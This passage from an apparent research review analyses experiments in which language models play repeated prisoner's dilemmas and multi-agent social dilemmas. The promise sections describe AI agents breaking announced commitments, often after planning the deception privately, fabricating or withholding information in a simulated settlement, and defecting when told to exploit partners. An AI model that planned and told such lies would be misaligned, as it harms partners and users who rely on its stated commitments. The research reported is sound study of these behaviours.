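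The models responded much less to how long the repeated game would probably last. Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt giving the chance that the game ended after each round. They tested chances of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which correspond to a continuation probability δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.5 is the threshold for grim trigger. Claude kept to Forgiver throughout. GPT-5 changed little until the chance of ending rose from 20% to 50%, when its cooperation after exploiting a partner fell from 39 trials in 50 to 9. Gemini became steadily less willing to cooperate in the first round as the chance of ending rose. It cooperated in 49 trials in 50 at 1%, and in either 10 or 23 at 50%, since the paper's raw counts and its list of estimated strategies disagree. Llama lost its generosity and played almost pure grim trigger whenever the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, even 1%.

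Claude's steadiness had a price, which a short calculation shows. A partner that always defects against Forgiver gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver retaliates for one round and then cooperates. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. If the game never ends, the defector gains nothing. If it might end, the defector comes out ahead because the 5 comes before the 1:

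(5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) compared with 3/(1 − δ)

Defecting earns an expected 2/(1 + δ) points more than cooperating. At δ = 0.99 this is about 1 point in 300, so Pal and colleagues' finding that Claude's strategy stops being an equilibrium at that value is correct but hardly matters in practice. At δ = 0.5 the defector expects 7.3 points instead of 6, which is a real incentive to cheat.

A larger gain from defecting had a clearer effect. In another set of trials, players earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and *x* each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 + *x* and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore always gains a player *x* points in that round, and grim trigger sustains cooperation only if δ is at least *x*/10. As *x* rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 46 of 50 trials to 5, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from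 49 to 24. How often Llama forgave an exploiter varied without a pattern. Claude again played Forgiver at every value, although at *x* = 9 a constant defector would average 14 points a round against it, compared with 10 for cooperating.

Forgiver nevertheless did well when Pal and colleagues ran the models' inferred strategies against one another. Claude's entry won 12 of 15 tournaments, or 11 when no strategy met its own copy. Its rivals were the other four models' strategies, none of which always defected, so the ranking might not hold against other opponents.

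Pal and colleagues then had the models play each other for ten rounds. When the models were told they would play "at least 10 rounds", all of them cooperated in every round. When they were told they would play exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of every game, while the other four models still cooperated to the end. Like people, GPT-5 didn't apply backward induction, and against these partners it had no reason to. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points against a partner that cooperates throughout, while defecting from the start would have earned 14 against a grim-trigger player. GPT-5 was also the only model listed as using a high level of reasoning before answering, so the difference may come from deliberation rather than from its attitude towards partners.

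No agent defected before round ten, so these games contain no retaliation. Pal and colleagues' findings on retaliation come entirely from the invented histories.

### One sentence can reverse the strategy

Adding a short instruction changed the models' behavior the most. All five defected almost constantly when told to "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." When told to "Be a saint," four cooperated unconditionally, but Llama still retaliated against exploitation.

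Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt gave the models almost no new information, since the prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from nearly always cooperating in the first round to never doing so, and Claude also defected after mutual cooperation in all 50 trials. GPT-5 and Llama still always cooperated in the first round. In a repeated game with no stated end, constant defection is a poor way to earn points from a partner that retaliates, so the first three models seem to have treated the sentence as a request to be selfish rather than to work out how to earn the most points. Even "Play like a pro" moved Claude from Forgiver to something close to win-stay lose-shift, and Llama to grim trigger.

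A company that deploys a negotiating agent will almost certainly tell it to get a good deal, so tests with a neutral prompt may be poor evidence of how such an agent treats its partners.

### Tournaments against textbook strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros watched models play instead of asking them about invented rounds. They ran seven tournaments of five phases each. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies of each of ten classic strategies and two language models, and every agent played every other. Strategies with above-average scores received more copies in the next phase, and low-scoring ones lost copies. The models saw up to 20 previous rounds of the match and wrote a rationale for each of their 31,949 decisions.

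The first two tournaments used older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The next three used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a 10%, 25% and 75% chance of a match ending after each round. The sixth kept reintroducing a player that moved at random, and the seventh added Claude 3 Haiku and dropped most of the classic strategies. The table gives cooperation rates for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took part in all of the last five tournaments. "After exploitation" means after a round in which only the partner defected.

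| Tournament | GPT-4o mini, all moves | GPT-4o mini, after exploitation | Gemini 2.5 Flash, all moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 87.6% | 15.5% | 85.2% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 18.5% | 76.8% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 10%, with random players returning | 87.3% | 23.4% | 84.4% | 11.0% |
| 10%, mostly language models | 95.7% | 47.3% | 92.5% | 9.1% |

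In a tournament run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, which is too high for the threat of retaliation to support cooperation. Gemini switched to defection and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and had disappeared by the third phase. Among the rationales they classified, GPT-4o mini cooperated in all 10 of its cases and considered how long the match might last in only 3, while Gemini considered it in 146 of 148.

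In the seventh tournament, Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models. It cooperated after 62.6% of the rounds in which a partner had exploited it, and after 64.7% of the rounds in which it had exploited a partner. It still ended with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns the strategic fingerprints of Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The response rates support a real difference between the models tested. The survival results are much weaker evidence, because each tournament ran only once and a strategy often gained or lost only one or two copies. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate appears to be based on only six rounds. One small model per company is also not enough to show a company style. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both OpenAI models, but in Pal and colleagues' main experiment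 one never resumed cooperation after mutual defection and the other always did.

### Newer models that write whole strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) covers mostly newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study extends an earlier benchmark by Willis and colleagues, in which a model writes a complete strategy in plain language instead of choosing single moves, and a model then turns that strategy into code. Each of the four models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. Every strategy then played matches of 1,000 rounds against the others.

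Of the strategies the models wrote, the neutral ones come closest to showing a default disposition. With openly game-theoretic prompts, they cooperated with one another at least 88% of the time for all four models. Against aggressive strategies, their cooperation fell to 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29% for Claude, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of these rates was within about a tenth of a percentage point of the rate at which the aggressive strategies cooperated with them. The neutral strategies therefore returned about as much cooperation as they received, as tit-for-tat would, though other reciprocal strategies could produce the same match.

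Zúñiga Bolívar simulated evolution in populations of 12 agents, in which those with higher payoffs reproduced more often until only one attitude remained. With equal numbers at the start, cooperative strategies won more often than aggressive or neutral ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations. This would be expected if the cooperative strategies relied on retaliation and couldn't tell accidental defections from deliberate ones.

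GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative results and Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive ones support Payne and Alloui-Cros's fingerprints less strongly than the paper suggests. Aggression failed in GPT-5.4 Mini's populations mainly because its aggressive strategies were crude. They defected almost constantly and earned about 1.06 points a round, barely more than they would from mutual defection. Its neutral strategies also retaliated almost every time, whereas GPT-4o mini's forgiveness left it open to exploitation. The two Google models also differed widely from each other. Each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so coding skill may explain some of the gap between companies.

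### Does the size of the numbers matter?

If every payoff in a game grows a hundredfold, the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation grow in proportion, so the threshold for δ doesn't change. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether scaling also leaves models' behavior unchanged. They framed the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and multiplied these by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played a copy of itself for ten rounds, with the length announced, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. The prompt also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The 10,000 games produced 200,000 decisions.

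| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. Other models changed in different directions, so the average cooperation rate across all five varied by only 15 percentage points, much less than Grok's. The prompt's language also changed the size of the effect, by a factor of about two within each model. Part of that difference may come from the translation rather than the language itself, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

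The personality instruction sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini behaved as instructed, but Qwen still cooperated 68 percentage points more often in its selfish role. The interrogation story could be partly responsible, since a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police. But that wouldn't explain why larger penalties reversed the effect in Claude and Gemini, and Han and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify the cause.

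Han and colleagues' results also give reason not to read too much into strategy names. They compared each ten-round game with four textbook strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Most games matched none of them cleanly. About 95% of the games that their classifier labelled tit-for-tat were not clean matches, only closer to it than to the other three. This is partly because the list omits grim trigger and Forgiver, two of the strategies that Pal and colleagues inferred. But Han and colleagues also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, which is persistence rather than reciprocity.

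### Unforgiving GPT-4 and lenient Llama 2

Pal and colleagues summarise two studies of older models that seem to contradict each other. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play ten-round games and found that GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger. It cooperated at first but stopped for good after its partner defected once. In *Nicer than Humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello matched models for 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They found GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more cooperative and forgiving than people. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50.

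The choice of model alone can produce a gap this large. Fontana and colleagues also tested Llama 3 in the same games, and it behaved like grim trigger unless its partner always cooperated. The prompt can also produce such a gap. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner might make mistakes, it became willing to cooperate again after a defection. Llama 3.3 changed in the opposite direction, from generosity to grim trigger, when told that the game might end.

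The evidence on how models respond to partners is harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini forgave exploitation about three times as often when it faced mostly other language models as it did in a mixed field with the same chance of a match ending. The model and its instructions were the same, but the matches had different histories. The category "only the partner defected" includes both a lone defection after ten rounds of cooperation and a fifth defection in a row, and a sensible player might forgive one and not the other. In Fontana and colleagues' study, the random partners often defected repeatedly, which makes Llama 2's leniency harder to justify.

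Both papers tested Llama 2, but only Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4. The papers also differ in prompt, partner and length, so we can't tell exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap. The model is the best-supported explanation, since Fontana and colleagues varied it while holding the other conditions fixed. Han and colleagues' later data also support this explanation, because most of the variation in cooperation came from the model and from how each model reacted to the prompt's language. Still, changing a sentence in the prompt was enough to make GPT-4 forgiving, so neither study established a fixed trait of the model it tested, let alone of language models in general.

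Pal and colleagues report a similar disagreement over how models respond to a chance that the game will end. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned such a chance, however small. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, kept cooperating at every probability Pal and colleagues tried.

### Are the models reciting a famous game?

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games. A model trained on Axelrod's advice could play tit-for-tat by repeating that advice. If so, its good conduct might not carry over to a dilemma it doesn't recognise.

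Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the game rather than repeating strategies from their training text. Their tournaments created situations that no earlier text described, models that had presumably read the same literature played differently, and the written rationales adapted to the partner and the expected length of the match. They also take some mistakes as a sign that the written reasoning determined the move. For example, in the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini wrongly calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.33, and then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament.

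The example also supports the view that models are recalling the literature. In the same rationale, the model named the prisoner's dilemma, recommended tit-for-tat and described it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which is Axelrod's advice almost word for word. Differences between models don't rule out recall, because further training could lead two models to draw on different parts of the same literature. A rationale that fits the move may have helped cause it, or both may come from the same tendency to cooperate.

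A better test is to disguise the game, most simply by renaming the moves. Akata and colleagues renamed the moves and replaced points with dollars or coins, with little effect on GPT-4. Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R, but their main experiment kept the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, which may be as recognisable as the game's name. Their trials with strategies that depend on the previous two rounds are a stronger test, because theorists have written much less about such strategies. In those trials, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate with their own copies and form an equilibrium, but Gemini and Llama didn't.

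Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game more fully, as a realistic situation such as a trade negotiation. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over the simulated population in runs without errors. If the three attitudes did equally well, aggressive strategies would take over about 33% of the time when all three started in equal numbers and 67% when aggressive strategies started as the majority.

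| Model | Equal start, open game | Equal start, disguised | Aggressive majority, open game | Aggressive majority, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |

When the game was disguised, cooperation kept an advantage, but a smaller one in every model. So recognizing the game can't explain all the cooperation, though familiar wording apparently contributes. However, the disguised strategies were later translated back into the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, and the game could have been recognized at that step. The comparison also uses only one set of 25 strategies per attitude, and another run might give a different result.

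Games in which the famous advice is wrong would make it easier to tell whether a model is recalling that advice or calculating its best move. The advice fails in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, because the partner can't retaliate afterward. Claude and GPT-4o always defected in single-round games but cooperated in the last of ten rounds, even though the prompt clearly marked it as the last and the incentives were the same as in a single-round game. This is what one would expect if the models had learned "defect once, cooperate repeatedly" and applied whichever half fit the description. Of the five models, only GPT-5 treated the last round differently from the first nine.

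## Do language models keep promises, and how do they treat partners who do not?

The models in the last section chose their moves without exchanging messages. When agents can announce their moves beforehand, a partner can break its word, whether or not it defects. This section covers only promises the agent could have kept, while *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise things their tools or memory never allowed them to do.

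The main evidence on promises in repeated games comes from *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five.

### Plan, announcement and move

Each group played ten rounds of three stages. An agent first wrote a private plan, giving the move it intended, what it would announce and how it would react to the others' announcements. The agents then announced their moves one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and its own plan again, and privately chose its actual move. The announcements were cheap talk, so breaking one carried no penalty in itself.

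After the round, each agent saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. It then wrote a short assessment of every other agent, with a trust score from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). These assessments and scores went into the prompt for its next private plan. The published planning prompts contain no other record of earlier rounds.

In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap meal is worth 5 to the person eating it and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gets 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only a fifth of that increase, or 1.2. The diner therefore ends up 3.8 better off whatever the others order, and each of the other four ends up 1.2 worse off.

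| Others ordering expensive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders cheap | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Agent orders expensive | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Ordering the expensive meal strictly dominates, but if all five players order it, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if all ordered the cheap meal. If all five use grim trigger, they can sustain cheap meals when the continuation probability δ is at least 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79.

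### Planned and unplanned promise-breaking

There are four categories, depending on whether the announcement matches the plan and whether the move matches the announcement. The table shows an example of each from the Diner's Dilemma.

| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Fully honest |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Intended deceptive |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive deviation |
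| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception |

Only impulsive deviation and premeditated deception involve a broken promise. The premeditation rate is the share of broken promises that the agent had already planned to break:

premeditation rate = premeditated ÷ (premeditated + impulsive)

In one game, 1.3% of GPT's choices were premeditated deceptions and 27.9% were impulsive deviations, so premeditated deceptions made up 4.5% of the two combined. The definition of premeditated is slightly unclear in games where agents choose a number. If an agent plans to catch five fish, announces three and catches four, the published formula counts this as premeditated, but according to the accompanying text it shouldn't.

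Shi and colleagues ran 126 conditions 20 times each, which produced about 126,000 moves. In 18 of the conditions, one for each combination of three models and six games, all five agents used the same model. The other 108 mixed two models. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the same-model conditions.

| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
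|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive meal | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay at home; going pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not; everyone loses 5 points if nobody does | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
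| Public goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a shared pot | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5; the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0 | 25.0 |

Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% depending on the game, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%, so a single figure for a model's honesty would mean very little.

Weakest Link gives agents almost no reason to break a promise, so Claude's perfect record in that game isn't evidence that it resists temptation. Each agent gets 3 points for every unit of the group's lowest effort and loses 2 for every unit of its own. If everyone has announced an effort of 5, an agent earns 5 points by keeping its promise and only 4 by cutting its effort to 4.

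The Volunteer's Dilemma does give agents a reason to break a promise to volunteer, because a volunteer gets 0 and an agent that leaves the job to someone else gets 1. In the first round, about 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and then didn't. Both models' average payoff in that round was −5, which is possible only if nobody volunteered in any of the 20 repetitions, so the broken promises hurt all the agents, including those that broke them.

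Across all 18 single-model conditions, about four fifths of broken promises were premeditated, meaning that the agent had planned to break them. In the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the premeditation rate was above 90% for every model. But the models wrote these plans as text, which, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, may not reflect the process that produced the move. The procedure may also have raised the rate, because the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the answers could differ, and the final prompt reminded the agent of its plan.

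### A broken promise can be harmless

GPT and Llama agents broke nearly all their promises in the Diner's Dilemma. The GPT agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00 points a round. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which is the cooperative choice, and averaged 2.99 points, almost the most that five agents can earn by all cooperating.

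Llama's promises in the El Farol Bar game were also mostly false, but they gained the group nothing. Going to the bar earns 10 points if no more than two of the five agents go. The Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home, averaging 0.01 points. Each may have expected a crowd after hearing the others' announcements, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

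### Ten rounds of promises

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time, including a steady, high rate of broken promises, a quick drop, and a slower decline. GPT consistently broke 90% to 100% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama consistently broke more than 80% in the public goods game. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, then stayed between 12% and 28%. Rates fell more slowly in Weakest Link, where Llama went from 72% to 10%, and in the Tragedy of the Commons, where Claude went from 95% to 41%.

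GPT broke its promises more often as the Volunteer's Dilemma went on, from 10% in the first round to around a third from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues think it learned to rely on other volunteers. They call this the only case of rising deception, but Llama's rate in the same game also rose. It dropped sharply after the first round, then climbed from 41% in the second to 70% in the last.

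Models that became more honest did not necessarily become more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude stopped announcing cheap meals but kept ordering expensive ones, and it earned 2 points in nearly every round. In the public goods game, five agents start each round with 5 tokens apiece, and the pot grows by half before they share it. Average earnings are therefore 5 plus half the average contribution, which lets readers calculate the average contribution from the reported payoffs.

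| Model | Promises broken, round 1 | Promises broken, round 10 | Average contribution, round 1 | Average contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT and Claude both started by promising contributions that they mostly didn't make, and both were nearly always truthful by the end. GPT became truthful by admitting that it would contribute nothing, and Claude by starting to contribute. Counting only broken promises would miss this difference.

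### One Llama agent among four Claude agents

Shi and colleagues then put one agent in a group of four that used a different company's model. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, the Llama agent earned 0.82 and each GPT agent earned 2.37. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

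Each order changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, so the averages reveal who ordered what. Suppose the four Claude agents always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in a share *x* of rounds. Llama then got −1.8 in those rounds and 2 in the others, so

2 − 3.8*x* = 0.02

which makes *x* about 0.52. Each Claude agent would average 2 + 1.2*x*, which matches the reported 2.62. The same calculation for the group with four GPT agents shows that they also always ordered the expensive meal, and that Llama ordered the cheap one about 31% of the time.

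Llama could have earned 2 points a round by ordering the expensive meal every time, as much as anyone earns when the whole group orders it. Tit-for-tat or grim trigger would have stopped its losses in the second round. Llama instead kept ordering the cheap meal about half the time, and each time it did, it lost 3.8 points and gave each Claude agent 1.2.

Llama agents were tolerant even when they were in the majority. When one Claude agent played with four Llama agents and announced first, it averaged 5.99 points and each Llama agent averaged 1.95. These figures imply that Claude ordered the expensive meal about 89% of the time and that the Llama agents still ordered the cheap one about 92% of the time. Each Llama agent would have earned slightly more if all five agents had ordered the expensive meal.

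### Did Llama believe false promises?

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama loses because it treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own order to it, while Claude and GPT treat announcements as cheap talk. They add that Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. That would fit their explanation, since hearing more announcements wouldn't help Llama if it trusts them.

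The paper's detailed results don't fit this explanation well. When Llama announced first among Claude agents, the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements. Since they always ordered expensive meals, they must usually have announced expensive meals. The GPT agents broke 79%, which means they usually promised cheap meals. If false promises had drawn Llama into cooperating, it should have ordered the cheap meal more often with GPT than with Claude, but it did so 31% of the time with GPT and 52% with Claude.

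A simpler explanation is that Llama kept the habit it showed among its own copies, announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. The Claude agents always ordered the expensive meal, and their orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, so Llama must have announced the expensive meal in about 80% of rounds. It also broke 55% of its announcements, so most of its cheap orders must have followed an announcement of the expensive meal. The habit worked well in an all-Llama group but badly among the Claude agents.

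Either explanation supports Shi and colleagues' practical advice to test the actual combination of models before deploying it. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs had a similar problem when they met partners they hadn't trained with.

The pattern may not hold for every mix of Llama and GPT. In a group of two Llama and three GPT agents, the reported averages are 4.38 for Llama and 1.53 for GPT, the reverse of the earlier result. To produce those figures, the GPT agents would have had to order the cheap meal about 90% of the time. GPT may behave very differently in that group, or the two models' labels may be swapped in the paper's results for this condition.

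A payoff gap also isn't always exploitation. In the El Farol Bar, a Claude agent announcing first among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 points, while they averaged 0.04. The Llama agents were staying at home, as they did in all-Llama groups, so they lost almost nothing when Claude went to the nearly empty bar. Shi and colleagues write that the gaps in this game are below 0.40, but their full results include this gap and even larger ones.

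### What the trust scores recorded

The trust scores should show whether agents noticed when others broke promises or defected. The table gives average scores from the Diner's Dilemma. In the mixed groups, the single agent announced first.

| Group | Who scored whom | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | What the scored agents ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four Claude | Llama scored Claude | 2.08 | 3.27 | Expensive |
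| One Llama, four GPT | Llama scored GPT | 1.21 | 1.77 | Expensive |
| One GPT, four Claude | Claude scored GPT | 2.76 | 4.06 | Expensive |
| One GPT, four Claude | GPT scored Claude | 2.86 | 3.56 | Expensive |
| One Claude, four GPT | Claude scored GPT | 1.28 | 2.17 | Expensive |
| Five Llama | Llama scored Llama | 1.09 | 1.05 | Cheap, almost always |

The trust scores mainly reflected whether an agent did what it said it would do. The Llama agents, the only ones in the table that cooperated, ordered cheap meals for one another round after round. They still gave one another the lowest scores in the table, almost the lowest possible, because they had announced expensive meals. Llama's trust in the Claude agents rose while it kept losing points to them. The scale is easy to misread because its bottom end covers both lying and defecting.

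Claude and GPT agents show the same thing more clearly. Shi and colleagues report that in the first round both models announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round both truthfully announced expensive meals, and trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0. Every agent still earned 2 points a round because they all kept defecting. This account fits the detailed results for one GPT agent among four Claude agents, but not for one Claude agent among four GPT agents. In that second group, GPT broke 66% of its announcements over the ten rounds and trust stayed lower, although everyone again earned 2 points.

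Shi and colleagues gave every group the scores and written assessments, so there is no comparison group to show whether the scores changed what agents did. In the Diner's Dilemma, there is little sign that low trust made agents cooperate less, since the all-Llama groups had the lowest trust but cooperated almost completely. Low trust may have affected announcements instead. After the first round, Claude agents in all-Claude groups gave one another the lowest score, and in the next round 94% of their announcements were true. But they had also just seen that everyone's promises were false, which alone could explain the change.

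### Promises the model didn't make itself

The models in *When Agents Lie* chose their own promises, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier single-round study by the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), assigned them. Each model received a prompt stating what it and the others had announced, then chose its actual move. The study tested nine models on every possible combination of announcements in the same six games, with groups of three, four and five. On average, the models broke the assigned promise in 56.6% of scenarios.

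That figure includes many cases in which breaking the promise was sensible. Suppose a model in a group of five announces that it will catch 5 fish, and the others announce a total of 12. If all five keep their promises, they catch 17 fish, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches 3 instead, it breaks its promise but saves everyone's catch. The researchers therefore sorted broken promises by their effects, assuming that the other agents kept their promises.

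| Effect of breaking the promise | Name | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains, group doesn't lose | Win-win | 72.9% |
| Agent gains, group loses | Selfish | 38.4% |
| Agent doesn't gain, group does | Altruistic | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | Sabotaging | 19.3% |

The models were about twice as likely to break a promise when doing so didn't hurt the group as when they would gain at the group's expense. This suggests some reluctance to harm others, though the comparison mixes different games. In the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, for instance, every profitable broken promise came at the group's expense.

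Shi and colleagues argue that models that break an assigned promise would probably break their own too. The repeated games are consistent with this, but an agent might be more likely to break a promise that someone else made for it. The 56.6% is an average over every possible announcement, including ones that no model would choose to make, so it doesn't estimate how often models break promises in practice.

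The single-round and repeated studies also seem to conflict on whether models plan to break their promises. In the single-round study, another model, GPT-5.1, rated how far the explanations behind 20,428 broken promises acknowledged the change from the announced move. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of the change. In the repeated games, agents usually wrote down in advance that they would not make the move they announced.

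Repetition is probably not the main reason for this difference, because agents already broke promises very often in the first round of several repeated games, before they had any shared history. The prompts are a more likely cause. The single-round prompt asked for a move and "brief reasoning", so a model could easily leave out the announcement, while the repeated game required a plan covering both the announcement and the move.

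### When agents can stay silent

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether their own procedure had produced the planned deception. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where the agents gathered resources and could say anything or stay silent. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and didn't mention deception or strategy.

The agents still deceived one another. Agents with fully aligned goals did so in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. The lower rate didn't mean the competing agents were more open, since they also communicated less and hoarded resources. As the settlement's resources ran down, fabrication became two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones.

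How often agents planned their deception depended heavily on their goals. Among aligned agents, about one deceptive round in five was premeditated, compared with four in five among competitive agents. The procedure with fixed announcements therefore can't be the only source of planned deception, but it did affect the form that deception took. Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information rather than say something false. In *When Agents Lie*, every agent had to make an announcement, so an agent could conceal its plans only by making a false one.

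### Comparison with people, and the missing penalty

Non-binding promises can make people more cooperative. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) had groups of five people play an online game that paid off only if cooperation continued down a chain of decisions. Requiring each person to make such a promise substantially increased cooperation. But the form of the promise may matter. In a trust game described in *Broken Promises*, a bare promise worked little better than no message, while messages that people wrote in their own words worked much better.

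The models in *When Agents Lie* could write a public message along with their announced move. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Claude groups still almost never cooperated. Llama groups cooperated, but not by keeping promises. These results don't show that promises matter less to language models than to people, because the games were different and Shi and colleagues had no comparison group without announcements. Their prompts also told each agent to maximise its payout. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction made Claude and GPT-4o defect in games where they otherwise cooperated.

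In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models and 50 people the same 24 games. The best models could match or exceed people's results, but people's actions, reasoning and statements were more consistent with one another. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, scored the reasoning, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An agent can also be consistent without keeping its promises, if it plans a lie, tells it and then acts as planned.

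The prompts in *When Agents Lie* also gave agents little reason to protect a relationship. They did not specify the number of rounds or indicate that another would follow, so agents did not know how likely another round was.

An agent also couldn't punish only the promise-breaker. It couldn't fine the promise-breaker or exclude it from the next meal, and withdrawing cooperation hurt everyone else too, as in the public goods game. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work, so their results don't show whether agents would use a targeted penalty or whether the threat of one would make others keep their promises. The Diplomacy experiments did test agents that punished broken agreements.

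## Will AI agents pay to punish?

A fine would have let the diners in *When Agents Lie* punish only the promise-breaker, but somebody has to pay to impose it. To study whether people will pay, economists add a second stage to the public goods game, in which players see one another's contributions and can spend money to take a larger amount from any other player.

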